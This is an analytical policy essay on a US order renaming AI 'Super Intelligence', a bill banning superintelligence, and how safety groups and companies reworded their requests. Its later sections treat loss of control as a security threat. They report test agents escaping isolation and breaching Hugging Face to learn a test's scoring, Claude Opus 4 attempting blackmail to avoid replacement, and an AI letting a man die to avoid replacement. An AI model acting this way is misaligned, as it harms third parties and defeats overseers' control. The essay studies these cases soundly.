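According to the full text printed in Hindustan Times, the order applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other "non-statutory documents" in the executive branch. Agencies don't have to rewrite earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants. Statutes also keep the old term, since only Congress can amend them.

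Trump also wrote that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". He didn't explain what an agency should do if, say, a company writes to it about an "AI" product.

The order defines "Super Intelligence" using an existing federal statute's definition of "artificial intelligence", which Biden's 2023 order also used. The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" therefore includes spam filters and banks' fraud detectors.

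Trump treated this definition as a stopgap. He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress that reflects the abilities of the latest systems. Kratsios also had to advise whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI and which laws would then need amending. The order requires him to send the draft to the president but not to publish it. Any bill based on the draft would go to Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

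Trump has tried to spread the term beyond the agencies. In October he posted that the White House considered anyone still using the old term "THE ENEMY!" On 28 November, annoyed by a Fox News presenter, he wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) "will soon be making that term mandatory" (Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*). *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?*, a report in the Tamil newspaper Maalaimalar, pointed out that the order doesn't bind independent regulators such as the SEC, private companies or the media. The SEC had not proposed a rule by then, and it would normally have to invite public comment before imposing one.

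### Trump's reasons and the critics' explanation

Trump argued in the order that today's systems "far exceed" what scientists imagined when they named the field 70 years ago, and that these systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. He wrote that the new term better captures their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and didn't mention any risks.

Trump gave a simpler reason when he told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). By then,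 the State Department had already told diplomats to use the new term in all communications, according to an email that the Associated Press obtained and Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία* described.

Critics thought Trump was treating public opposition to AI as an image problem. Hindustan Times wrote that he wanted to change increasingly negative perceptions of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) objected that a new name does nothing about electricity bills, noise from data centres or AI agents that go rogue.

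Trump's words support the critics, since "sounds fake" is a complaint about image. But he disliked the old name before most of the backlash. CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI. Here's what it includes* reported that he said "I can't stand it" about the word "artificial" when he launched his AI Action Plan in July 2025. The backlash may explain why he acted on that dislike in the autumn of 2026.

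### The researchers' meaning

Researchers' idea of superintelligence goes back to at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines more intelligent than itself. In a 1998 paper the philosopher Nick Bostrom described superintelligence as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* quotes his 2014 book, which defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains".

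People can argue about whether a particular system has reached the level of ability that Bostrom's definition requires, but every AI system meets Trump's definition, however weak it is. The companies that have adopted Trump's term don't claim to have built a superintelligence in the older sense, according to El Español's *Qué es la Superinteligencia* (2026).

Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* asks whether readers would take a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" to be about today's chatbots, agents that act on a user's behalf, or a future system smarter than any human. An SEC rule would extend the confusion to company filings. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing includes "existential risk to humanity" among its risk factors, and investors would struggle to tell whether a warning about "Super Intelligence" referred to products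 on sale now.

The new name could also lead people to trust AI too much. Tom's Guide notes that chatbots still invent facts and misread instructions, and a user who thinks of one as a super intelligence may be less likely to check its answers.

Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He explained in the same speech that he meant AI in general. Within a day, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people" and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Casar was answering a claim Trump hadn't quite made, but Trump had also said he would not rein the technology in, and he made no exception for the systems that worry Casar.

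### A ban on superintelligence under the official definition

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same week as Trump's speech. People who recklessly break certain parts of the act could go to prison for up to 20 years. If the order's definition applied, the ban would cover almost all software that makes predictions or recommendations, and an engineer who updated a spam filter could be committing a serious crime.

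The bill would not have this effect. It has its own definition, which courts would use if Congress passed the bill, because Trump's applies "except where otherwise provided by law".

The sponsors changed that definition before they introduced the bill. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, they defined superintelligence as AI that *exceeds* human performance "across most domains". Researchers usually call a system that only matches people artificial general intelligence (AGI). The early wording could have banned GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released that model on 3 September, the day Sanders floated the ban, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent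 AI* (2026)).

Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. Bostrom's definition does not include this criterion. A system that was good enough at hacking and manipulation could meet the criterion even if it were worse than people at most things.

The bill's broadest provision is a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) examines this ban from a libertarian point of view. The bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

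| Definition | A spam filter | Today's frontier models | A system far beyond people in nearly every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" in Trump's order | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Bostrom's "superintelligence" | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| "Artificial superintelligence" in the bill | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| "Precursor characteristics" in the bill | Not covered | Covered, in Reason's view | Covered |

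Reason's case for the last row relies on the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", the first trait on their list. The bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" this research, so Reason's reading is plausible even if today's models only speed up parts of it. The bill sounds like a ban on a future technology, but it may outlaw some current products. Casar has said, correctly, that it would not pause all AI systems. The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That threshold is a tenth of the one Biden used for most models in his reporting rules, but far more than a spam filter needs.

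Even if the bill's definition prevailed, Trump's order would require officials enforcing the ban to call ordinary AI "Super Intelligence" and the banned kind "artificial superintelligence", so a small business could easily misread their guidance. If Congress also adopted Kratsios's definition, a later bill that restricted "superintelligence" without defining it might apply to far more than its sponsors intended. Opponents of any ban could already use the government's own vocabulary to say that its supporters want to outlaw AI altogether.

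### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed the order hours after hosting nearly two dozen technology leaders at a lunch about the risks of AI. The same day, he signed a separate accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Stanciuc writes that these six executives signed the order, apparently confusing it with the accord.

El Español describes the accord's four promises about internal and independent controls as voluntary and lacking in detail. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These are ordinary tools of corporate governance, and their value depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who can test an unreleased model might find a dangerous ability that an auditor who only confirms that the company followed its own procedures would probably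 miss.

The accord creates no legal duty, so a company that breaks a promise would be embarrassed but not penalized. The administration wanted a voluntary accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

In September Trump had also announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI "czar", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. By 4 October the AI Force had become the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump's June order on testing had also given an intelligence official a leading role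 in overseeing AI.

The force has used stronger language than the accord, but its October demand for incident reports seems to be based on the accord. Federal enforcers would still need to find a breach of existing law to punish a company that ignored the demand.

### Promoting AI and protecting safety work

People who replaced "safety" with "security" or "reliability" were often trying to win over politicians who distrusted regulation. The new words described the work and still implied that something could go wrong. A minister who agrees to fund an "AI security" institute has accepted that AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands, and the institute's staff can use that to justify their tests.

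Trump was addressing different sceptics, the voters who distrust AI. Someone who accepts the term "Super Intelligence" accepts only that AI is impressive. The order does not forbid the word "safety" or change any agency's powers or budget. The American institute took its third name because of the order, but its duties stayed the same. By the five checks for dilution, the order has therefore done little direct damage to safety work.

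The order's main harm is that government scientists who want to warn about systems far more capable than people have lost the usual word for them, and the order offers no replacement. They can still describe such systems at length, but a long description is harder to use in a report title or a law.

The new name may also fail to reassure anyone. Sanders describes superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", operating beyond human control. People who have heard that description may be alarmed that the government now applies the word to systems already in use. Safety advocates could also benefit from the order, since an administration that calls these systems a new era of intelligence will find it harder to argue that they don't need testing before release.

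## How advocacy groups and AI companies changed their wording

AI safety advocates began preparing to change their language before Trump took office. After his election in November 2024, advice circulated among them to favour projects that also served American security and economic interests. The advisers recommended work on chip smuggling, cybersecurity at AI companies and limits on weapons-related uses of AI. They expected treaties that slow AI development to fail, because Trump disliked agreements that brought the United States no immediate benefit. They also saw the Pentagon as a possible ally, since it had far more money than the Commerce Department and Republicans were less likely to cut its budget.

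The advice covered which policies to ask for as well as how to describe them. An advocate who followed it would spend more time on export controls and less on a global pause. The advisers reasoned that Republicans had mostly complained about the parts of Biden's AI order on bias and discrimination, so much of the rest of the agenda might still find support.

Similar language appeared in the press within days of Vance's speech in Paris. In Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit, recommended chip export controls and federal support for American chipmaking. He said these would improve "AI safety and security" and also fit the administration's commitment to innovation: "They are two sides of the same coin." Support for chipmaking clearly helps innovation, but how it makes AI safer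 is less clear, since more American chips would also let companies train more powerful models sooner.

Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute mentioned a "strategic advantage over China" but still referred to "preventing catastrophic risks." The Responsible AI Institute backed away from policy advocacy instead of rewording its case, and turned to building tools that help its corporate members manage risk.

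Some newer groups put "secure" in their names. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored California's 2025 law on frontier models, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI. Neither group has an earlier name to compare, so what they ask for is a better guide to what they mean by "secure". The California law covers some incidents in which a developer loses control of a model, so it goes beyond protection against attackers.

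### The submissions on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The White House (2025) counted more than 10,000 comments by the deadline of 15 March. The post *Request for Information for a new US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)* urged advocates to take part. It warned that officials might not be receptive to safety concerns but suggested raising them anyway, because commenting took little effort.

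Concern about China came up in nearly every submission that Just Security reviewed. The Federation of American Scientists called its response *Securing American AI Leadership*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, offered ways to "build trust in American AI" and "deny advantages to adversaries" in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' joint body, described its purpose as "secure development" in its *FMF Response* (2025). It kept the word "safety" but put it after "security", asking the government to support the "science of AI security and safety".

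Groups did not have to adopt the new wording. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, still asked the administration to deal with privacy violations and discrimination, and wanted NIST to assess whether AI systems were fair.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the Senate written testimony in 2023. Altman (2023) called regulation "essential" in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. Amodei (2023) asked for compulsory tests before release in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. Anthropic made further requests in *The case for targeted regulation* in October 2024. The table compares these statements with what OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2025) told the White House in March 2025.

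| Company | Request in 2023 or 2024 | Nearest request in March 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences or registration for the most capable models | Voluntary partnership with the government | Disappeared |
| OpenAI | Internal and external tests before release, with published results | Optional testing at secure federal sites | Survived only as an option |
| OpenAI | Safety standards that a broad range of experts would keep up to date | Technical standards for national security risks | Survived in a narrower form |
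| OpenAI | International cooperation on safety, perhaps with intergovernmental oversight | Worldwide adoption of American AI | Disappeared |
| Anthropic | Compulsory safety tests before release | More government capacity to test, and compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks | Became conditional |
| Anthropic | Tests that might also cover bias, misinformation, privacy and child safety | None among its security proposals | Disappeared |
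| Anthropic | Tests of whether a system can escape control | A study of control over "highly agentic models" | Renamed as a security study |
| Anthropic | Published safety policies and risk evaluations | None among its security proposals | Disappeared |
| Anthropic | Protection for chips and model weights | Tighter export controls and better security at AI companies | Survived and grew |

OpenAI moved further. Altman had proposed licensing by an American or global agency, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). By March 2025 the company wanted to work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and, in return, to be protected from state laws such as SB 1047. That California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the largest developers to document and review their most advanced models. OpenAI described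 the bill as regulation of "frontier model security" and cited national security in asking for relief from such laws.

OpenAI made other commercial requests in the same terms. It told the White House that its freedom to train models on copyrighted work was "a matter of national security", because Chinese developers would use the same material regardless. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

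Trump's return explains only part of the change. The AI Now Institute points out that in fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. That dates the reversal to about August 2024, when Biden was still president and the California legislature was about to pass SB 1047. OpenAI therefore changed its policy when it faced an actual bill, and changed its wording later.

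OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single "front door" for industry, which would compare American AI with that of adversaries and check foreign models for back doors. Three months later, Lutnick gave the renamed institute very similar duties. He may not have taken them from OpenAI, but the result was much closer to what the company requested in 2025 than to what it requested in 2023.

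Anthropic needed less new vocabulary. In 2023 Amodei had already warned senators of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" and wanted the country to keep its lead in AI. He said the lead would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". In 2025, however, Anthropic began by supporting "America's dominance and leadership" and gave economic competitiveness and national security as the reasons.

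The company also changed how it described itself. Axios (2023) called it "a self-described AI safety and research company". In its submission, the company said it was building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems. This description dropped the word "safety" but kept the idea of human control, since a steerable system is one that people can direct. Amodei's suggestion of testing whether systems can escape control had shrunk to one item on a list about protecting AI companies from theft.

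A reader of Anthropic's recommendations complained that if building AI were like making a car, there should be seatbelts and perhaps a speed limit, not just testing afterwards. In 2023, Amodei had used a similar comparison to ask for more than the recommendations did. He said that powerful models, like cars and aeroplanes, could be "lethal if designed badly", and that companies should not release them until they had passed rigorous safety tests.

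Anthropic later revived several of its earlier requests. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, it proposed that the largest developers disclose their safety practices, but wanted any rules to be "lightweight and flexible". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), it listed loss of control among the main risks and wrote that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". Quartz (2026) reported that the company now wanted Congress to require independent safety tests and let the government block dangerous releases.

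In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that tests should become compulsory if there was evidence of critical national security risks. By June 2026 it had built Mythos, which arguably provided that evidence. The company's stated position over three years is therefore consistent. Outsiders can't tell whether it was really waiting for evidence in 2025 or expected the administration to reject a firmer request, because it would have written the same submission in either case.

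### Two advocacy groups

The Center for AI Policy renamed its main request. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, the group's notes on the session at which Amodei testified, highlighted his call for "safety tests" before release. The top priority in its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) was "third-party national security audits". The notes are weak evidence of the group's own programme, since they mostly show which of other people's ideas it liked. Still, the group supports examining advanced models in both texts, and in the later one it wants someone other than the developer to do it.

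The group's other requests in 2025 mixed old and new subjects: research into how AI systems reach their outputs, emergency planning with AI developers, data collection on cyber incidents, more agents to enforce chip export controls, and protection against drone attacks. It also promised that audits would promote "human flourishing". Eight months earlier, it had questioned what that phrase meant in the Republican platform.

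The group called current AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable", where an earlier advocate would have written "unsafe", but it was open about its larger fear. Its examples included models that deceive their creators and refuse to shut down, and it warned that a "total loss of control" could kill millions of people. It was more cautious about calling for compulsory measures. The word "mandatory" does not appear in the summary of its submission, but the group used it in the headline of a press release the next day, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025).

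The Center for AI Safety departed further from its earlier language. Its best-known text was a 2023 statement on AI risk, which Amodei signed and cited to senators when discussing threats to "humanity as a whole". Two years later, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* grouped its requests under nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. That summary uses "safety" only in the names of organisations. It describes dangers from "rogue actors" and rival states, and does not mention AI systems acting on their own.

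The 2023 statement set out no policies, so it isn't evidence that the group later abandoned any. Some of its 2025 requests were familiar from the wider safety agenda. The group wanted stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers, much like the duties Trump had revoked with Biden's order, and listed them under "deterrence". Other requests would have been surprising from a safety organisation in 2023, such as offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from risky AI projects. The group also suggested that the AI Safety Institute might focus on enforcing export controls, which could have left the government without its main team of model testers. Anthropic, by contrast, asked the government to preserve the institute and expand its testing.

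### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that new wording achieves much. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, he argues that framing worked in 2023 because few politicians knew anything about AI or had already formed an opinion on it. Advocates could explain the technology and supply their own conclusions at the same time, talking about national security to conservatives and about reining in big technology companies to liberals.

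By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and many associated AI safety with Biden. Leicht expects a Republican who hears a reworded proposal to ask whether the other side wanted the same thing last year. The experts also had reputations, and an aide could find out with a single search which side someone had taken on SB 1047.

He illustrates this with the biblical story of Saul, who became Paul. In his version, Saulus, the head of an AI safety organisation, returns to Congress as Paulus, the head of AI security. He still wants limits on open models and still warns about loss of control. Eventually someone asks how AI security differs from AI safety, and Paulus can't reply that he changed the wording because "security sounds great to Republicans".

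Leicht accepts that a new name can be useful if advocates first change what they ask for. He asks which of their 2023 policies they would give up, and says that adding export controls and secure data centres to the old list did not remove its political baggage. He concedes that a new name might catch on after some years, but thinks AI is advancing too quickly to wait.

The submissions support part of his argument. The Center for AI Policy's audits look much like Paulus's proposals, since the group kept the same test under a different adjective. The companies fit the argument less well. OpenAI stopped asking for licensing and Anthropic made compulsory testing conditional, so both had changed their proposals as well as their wording. Republicans had less reason to distrust the companies, but only because the companies were asking for less.

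One reader replied to Leicht that safety and security are different arguments. On this view, safety is the moral question of what harm "we" might do to others, while security is the strategic question of what harm others might do to us. Paulus could use this distinction, but it works best for dangers that come from an enemy. He would still have to explain why a malfunction at an American company belongs on the list.

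A second reply is that the approach got results. When the administration published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. It praised the sections on energy, federal adoption and safety testing. But Anthropic had an interest in claiming influence, and Trump needed little persuading to build power plants. Anthropic also wrote that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed, and these would have imposed costs on American companies. The White House mostly took what it already wanted, which fits Leicht's argument that support from both parties "has to be bought" with concessions.

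Testing is the best counterexample, because the administration distrusted the word "safety" but kept the institute that did the testing. Anthropic had asked for this, and Just Security found the same request in several submissions, including one from the Center for Data Innovation, which otherwise warned the government against a "risk-only" mindset. Support from a group with those views may have mattered more than any wording.

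### Candour

Rewording can succeed and still be dishonest. People who want something often give whichever of their reasons will appeal most to the listener. A cyclist who wants a bike lane for her own safety may tell shopkeepers that it will bring them customers. If she believes this and they can check it, she has not deceived them, and they can easily guess why she cares. But if she sees the lane as a first step towards closing the street to cars, the shopkeepers would be agreeing to something they might have refused if they had known her plan.

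To separate persuasion from concealment, it therefore helps to consider whether the speaker would admit the other reason if asked, and whether knowing it would change the listener's decision.

Amodei's 2023 testimony does well on both. He told senators that the long-term risks were hard to make policy about and might be best approached "indirectly", through nearer dangers that could serve as practice. He also wrote that strict testing could lead to a "substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be "a necessary outcome". A senator who supported tests for biological weapons after reading that knew the tests could slow AI development and serve as practice for the long-term risks.

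In its 2025 security proposals, Anthropic asked for testing capacity and said when tests should become compulsory, but it did not repeat Amodei's warning about a slowdown. The company was more open when it commented on a report written for California's governor, saying that it assessed its models for "misuse and autonomy risks" and referring to "safety and security". Leaving the warning out of the proposals falls short of deception, since Amodei's testimony was public. But a busy official who read only the proposals probably wouldn't have looked it up, and an administration committed to dominance would have wanted to know about the possibility of a slowdown.

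The Center for AI Policy put national security first but also told the White House that it feared people could lose control of AI entirely, which shows that advocates could have been more open. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was less direct, but it told officials that its requests were based on a published paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they could read the reasoning.

The same question applies to OpenAI, though the motive is different. If OpenAI stressed China to win freedom from state laws and access to copyrighted text, its less prominent reason was commercial. Most officials would have known that a company wants fewer rules and cheaper training data. They are less likely to guess from a request about chip exports that a safety group fears losing control of AI, so the group has more need to say so. Otherwise officials may order tests that cover only threats from attackers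 and never ask whether a model would resist being shut down.

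## Presenting loss of control as a national security threat

Some advocates tell security officials openly that they fear losing control of AI, and argue that it belongs among the threats those officials already guard against. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems acting outside human direction could do as much damage as a hostile state.
2. Preventing damage on that scale is part of a government's duty to keep its country secure.
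3. Security agencies are well placed to test for this danger and to prepare for it.

The argument that loss of control threatens national security doesn't depend on a human attacker, so it could bring back into official work the failures that "AI security" tends to leave out. RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, published a version of this argument in July 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, and recommends emergency plans for it.

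### As much damage as a hostile state

The best real-world evidence for the first premise is the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents it believed it had isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

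Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. For those four days, the public did not know that AI agents from a leading American company were the likely cause.

The agents had coordinated in large numbers and broken into a company, as an organised group of hackers might. But METR concluded that they attacked it mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. A hostile state would choose its targets for their value and might keep its access secret until a crisis. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents had such a plan.

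Other incidents have also done little damage compared with what a state could do. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of them affected an outside party. He estimated the total at over 80. Mitiga sells protection against such incidents, so he has an incentive to overstate the number, but even by the lower figure Hugging Face was not an isolated case. The victims included an Australian government health portal and the State Department, whose visa forms an Anthropic model had filled in.

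The first premise is about what AI systems *could* do, so a small toll to date doesn't refute it. Somani and colleagues base their case on future failures, and expect the danger to rise as people build AI into essential services. A failure in one network could then spread to others. An AI system that balances a power grid could hurt as many people as a foreign saboteur if it made a series of bad decisions on a very cold night, even without hiding or breaking into anything.

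A badly supervised AI system that many people depend on is a more plausible source of damage on the scale of a hostile state than a system with hostile aims, so the comparison with a state is partly misleading. Officials who rely on that comparison will look for hostile aims and could overlook poor supervision of widely used systems.

### Which agencies should do the work

Few people would deny that a government should protect its citizens from destruction on that scale. Under the second premise, this duty belongs to the government as a whole, which leaves open which officials should carry it out. A burst dam can kill as many people as an air raid, yet governments send engineers rather than intelligence officers to inspect dams.

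Witnesses made two nuclear comparisons before the House committee on competition with China on 25 June 2025, and each suggests putting different agencies in charge of AI. The defence scholar Thomas Mahnken said that export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the technology was well defined and only a small group of people had it (U.S. Congress, 2025). Someone who thinks of AI this way will want defence and intelligence agencies in charge.

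The other comparison, to nuclear power, came from Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, which Woolf describes as bipartisan in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Beall said that a hands-off approach had potentially led to an accident, after which regulators overreacted and the country lost access to nuclear energy. He said "smart guardrails" on AI now could help prevent a similar overreaction later.

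The history is doubtful if Beall meant the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because the federal government had been licensing civilian reactors for more than twenty years by then. Still, a reactor accident is a better analogy for loss of control than a bomb is, because it is unintended. The comparison also weakens the case for putting security agencies in charge, because a civilian agency regulates reactors in the United States.

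The third premise has some practical support. An intrusion by AI agents can look like one by human hackers, so the agencies that investigate hacking will come across loss of control even if it falls outside their remit. They also have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. MeriTalk reported that participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond. That is a good reason to prepare for them, and CISA already helps infrastructure companies prepare for cyber attacks.

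But these agencies know more about attackers than about why a model misbehaves. When an agent cheats on a test, its developers need to find out whether they rewarded cheating during training. That takes machine learning expertise, which is more common at AI companies and the renamed US institute than among people who trace foreign hackers. The premise supports including security agencies in the work, but doesn't show that they should lead it.

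### Deterrence without an adversary

Security agencies often try to deter enemies with threats, but it is hard to see what anyone could threaten an AI system with. Threatening to shut down a system that had learned to avoid shutdown might even give it a reason to hide.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, presents loss of control of AI as a threat to governments. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarised the paper as arguing that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security".

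The paper's best-known idea is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the reasoning. Great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops an AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. They will therefore stop the rival with cyber attacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. If each government expects this response, none has much reason to race for superintelligence.

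The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and competitiveness, which would use AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Varun Krovi of the CAIS Action Fund, the centre's advocacy arm, promoted all three as the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI and said they would "ensure U.S. leadership".

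In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks presented the same paper to people worried about AI safety. He told them that governments saw AI as a means to military dominance, and that voluntary pauses by industry could not change this. For that audience, MAIM's attraction was that it might slow the most dangerous projects without a treaty or any trust between rivals.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies two reasons why a government might take part in a system such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It might fear the risks of advanced AI itself, or fear that its opponent would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Only the first involves loss of control. A general who is certain that superintelligence will obey its makers could still support MAIM because he fears what a rival would do with it. This makes the proposal easier to sell to security officials, but they could adopt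 it without accepting that anyone might lose control of AI.

The same paper counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race, because each side would slow the other down. It considers deterrence especially important if strong evidence shows that a catastrophe or an adversary's decisive advantage is imminent and that people can do little to limit the risks. But it also raises serious objections. Deterrence would probably only delay AI progress, and sabotage could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became hard to sabotage by other means, governments could threaten them only with ballistic missiles, a dangerously unstable situation.

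As that last objection shows, MAIM conflicts with what security-minded advocates usually request. They want AI companies to protect model weights from theft, and a data centre that is well protected against theft is usually harder to sabotage too. Each security improvement would therefore make the milder forms of MAIM less likely to work. Governments could reduce this conflict by protecting stored weights more heavily than the power supply, but they would then have to leave expensive infrastructure exposed on purpose.

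MAIM also covers only part of the problem. It is meant to stop a government's bid for dominance, which takes months or years and needs buildings that a rival can see. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a company's routine test, and their attack lasted about three days. No foreign government would have had a reason to sabotage that test beforehand or time to respond once it went wrong.

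The proposal's success is hard to judge. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation, so no legislature has to adopt it. A government that secretly sabotaged a rival's project would also be unlikely to announce it.

MAIM is limited because there is nobody to deter when an AI agent goes rogue, but this doesn't defeat the wider argument that loss of control is a national security threat. Agencies can reduce the harm from rogue agents by finding and repairing weaknesses in computer networks, which works whether the intruder is a person or a machine. A government can also deter the companies that build the agents by fining them for carelessness.

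### Foreign models before American ones

Officials who think of AI as a security problem may also focus first on threats from abroad. This can easily happen even when witnesses want to discuss loss of control, as it did at the June 2025 hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that AI was dangerous because people could misuse it and because AI systems could "carry out actions which are not intended by their creators". He described an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a job as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that it would soon be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. Clark stressed that this was an extreme test and that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use, but said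 that models from every major AI company had behaved similarly in tests.

He then used the finding to make an argument about China: "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." His first recommendation was to strengthen controls on chip exports. The blackmail experiment was weak support for this, since it showed a failure in an American model. His claim that "we can manage this at home" has become harder to defend since the incidents of 2026, in which American companies, including Anthropic, failed to keep their own agents under control.

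The questions followed the same pattern. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the committee, showed a poster of the Chinese model DeepSeek agreeing to write a blog post promoting anorexia and Claude refusing. The subject came up at the hearing because the chatbot was Chinese, since eating disorders are not normally a national security matter.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, first asked Beall how important it was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips illegally. Beall called it one of the most critical national security issues of the time and said that more than 100,000 chips had reached China despite the controls. According to the newsletter Nimitz Tech, Mahnken warned that the United States could fall behind China if it inhibited its own innovation or let China steal its technology.

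These are natural subjects for a committee on China, but its members also discussed American models to some extent. Krishnamoorthi ended by asking Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI called Alex let a man called Kyle die because he planned to replace it. Clark confirmed the result. Many officials would not have expected to hear that a year earlier, and it came up in a committee devoted to a foreign threat.

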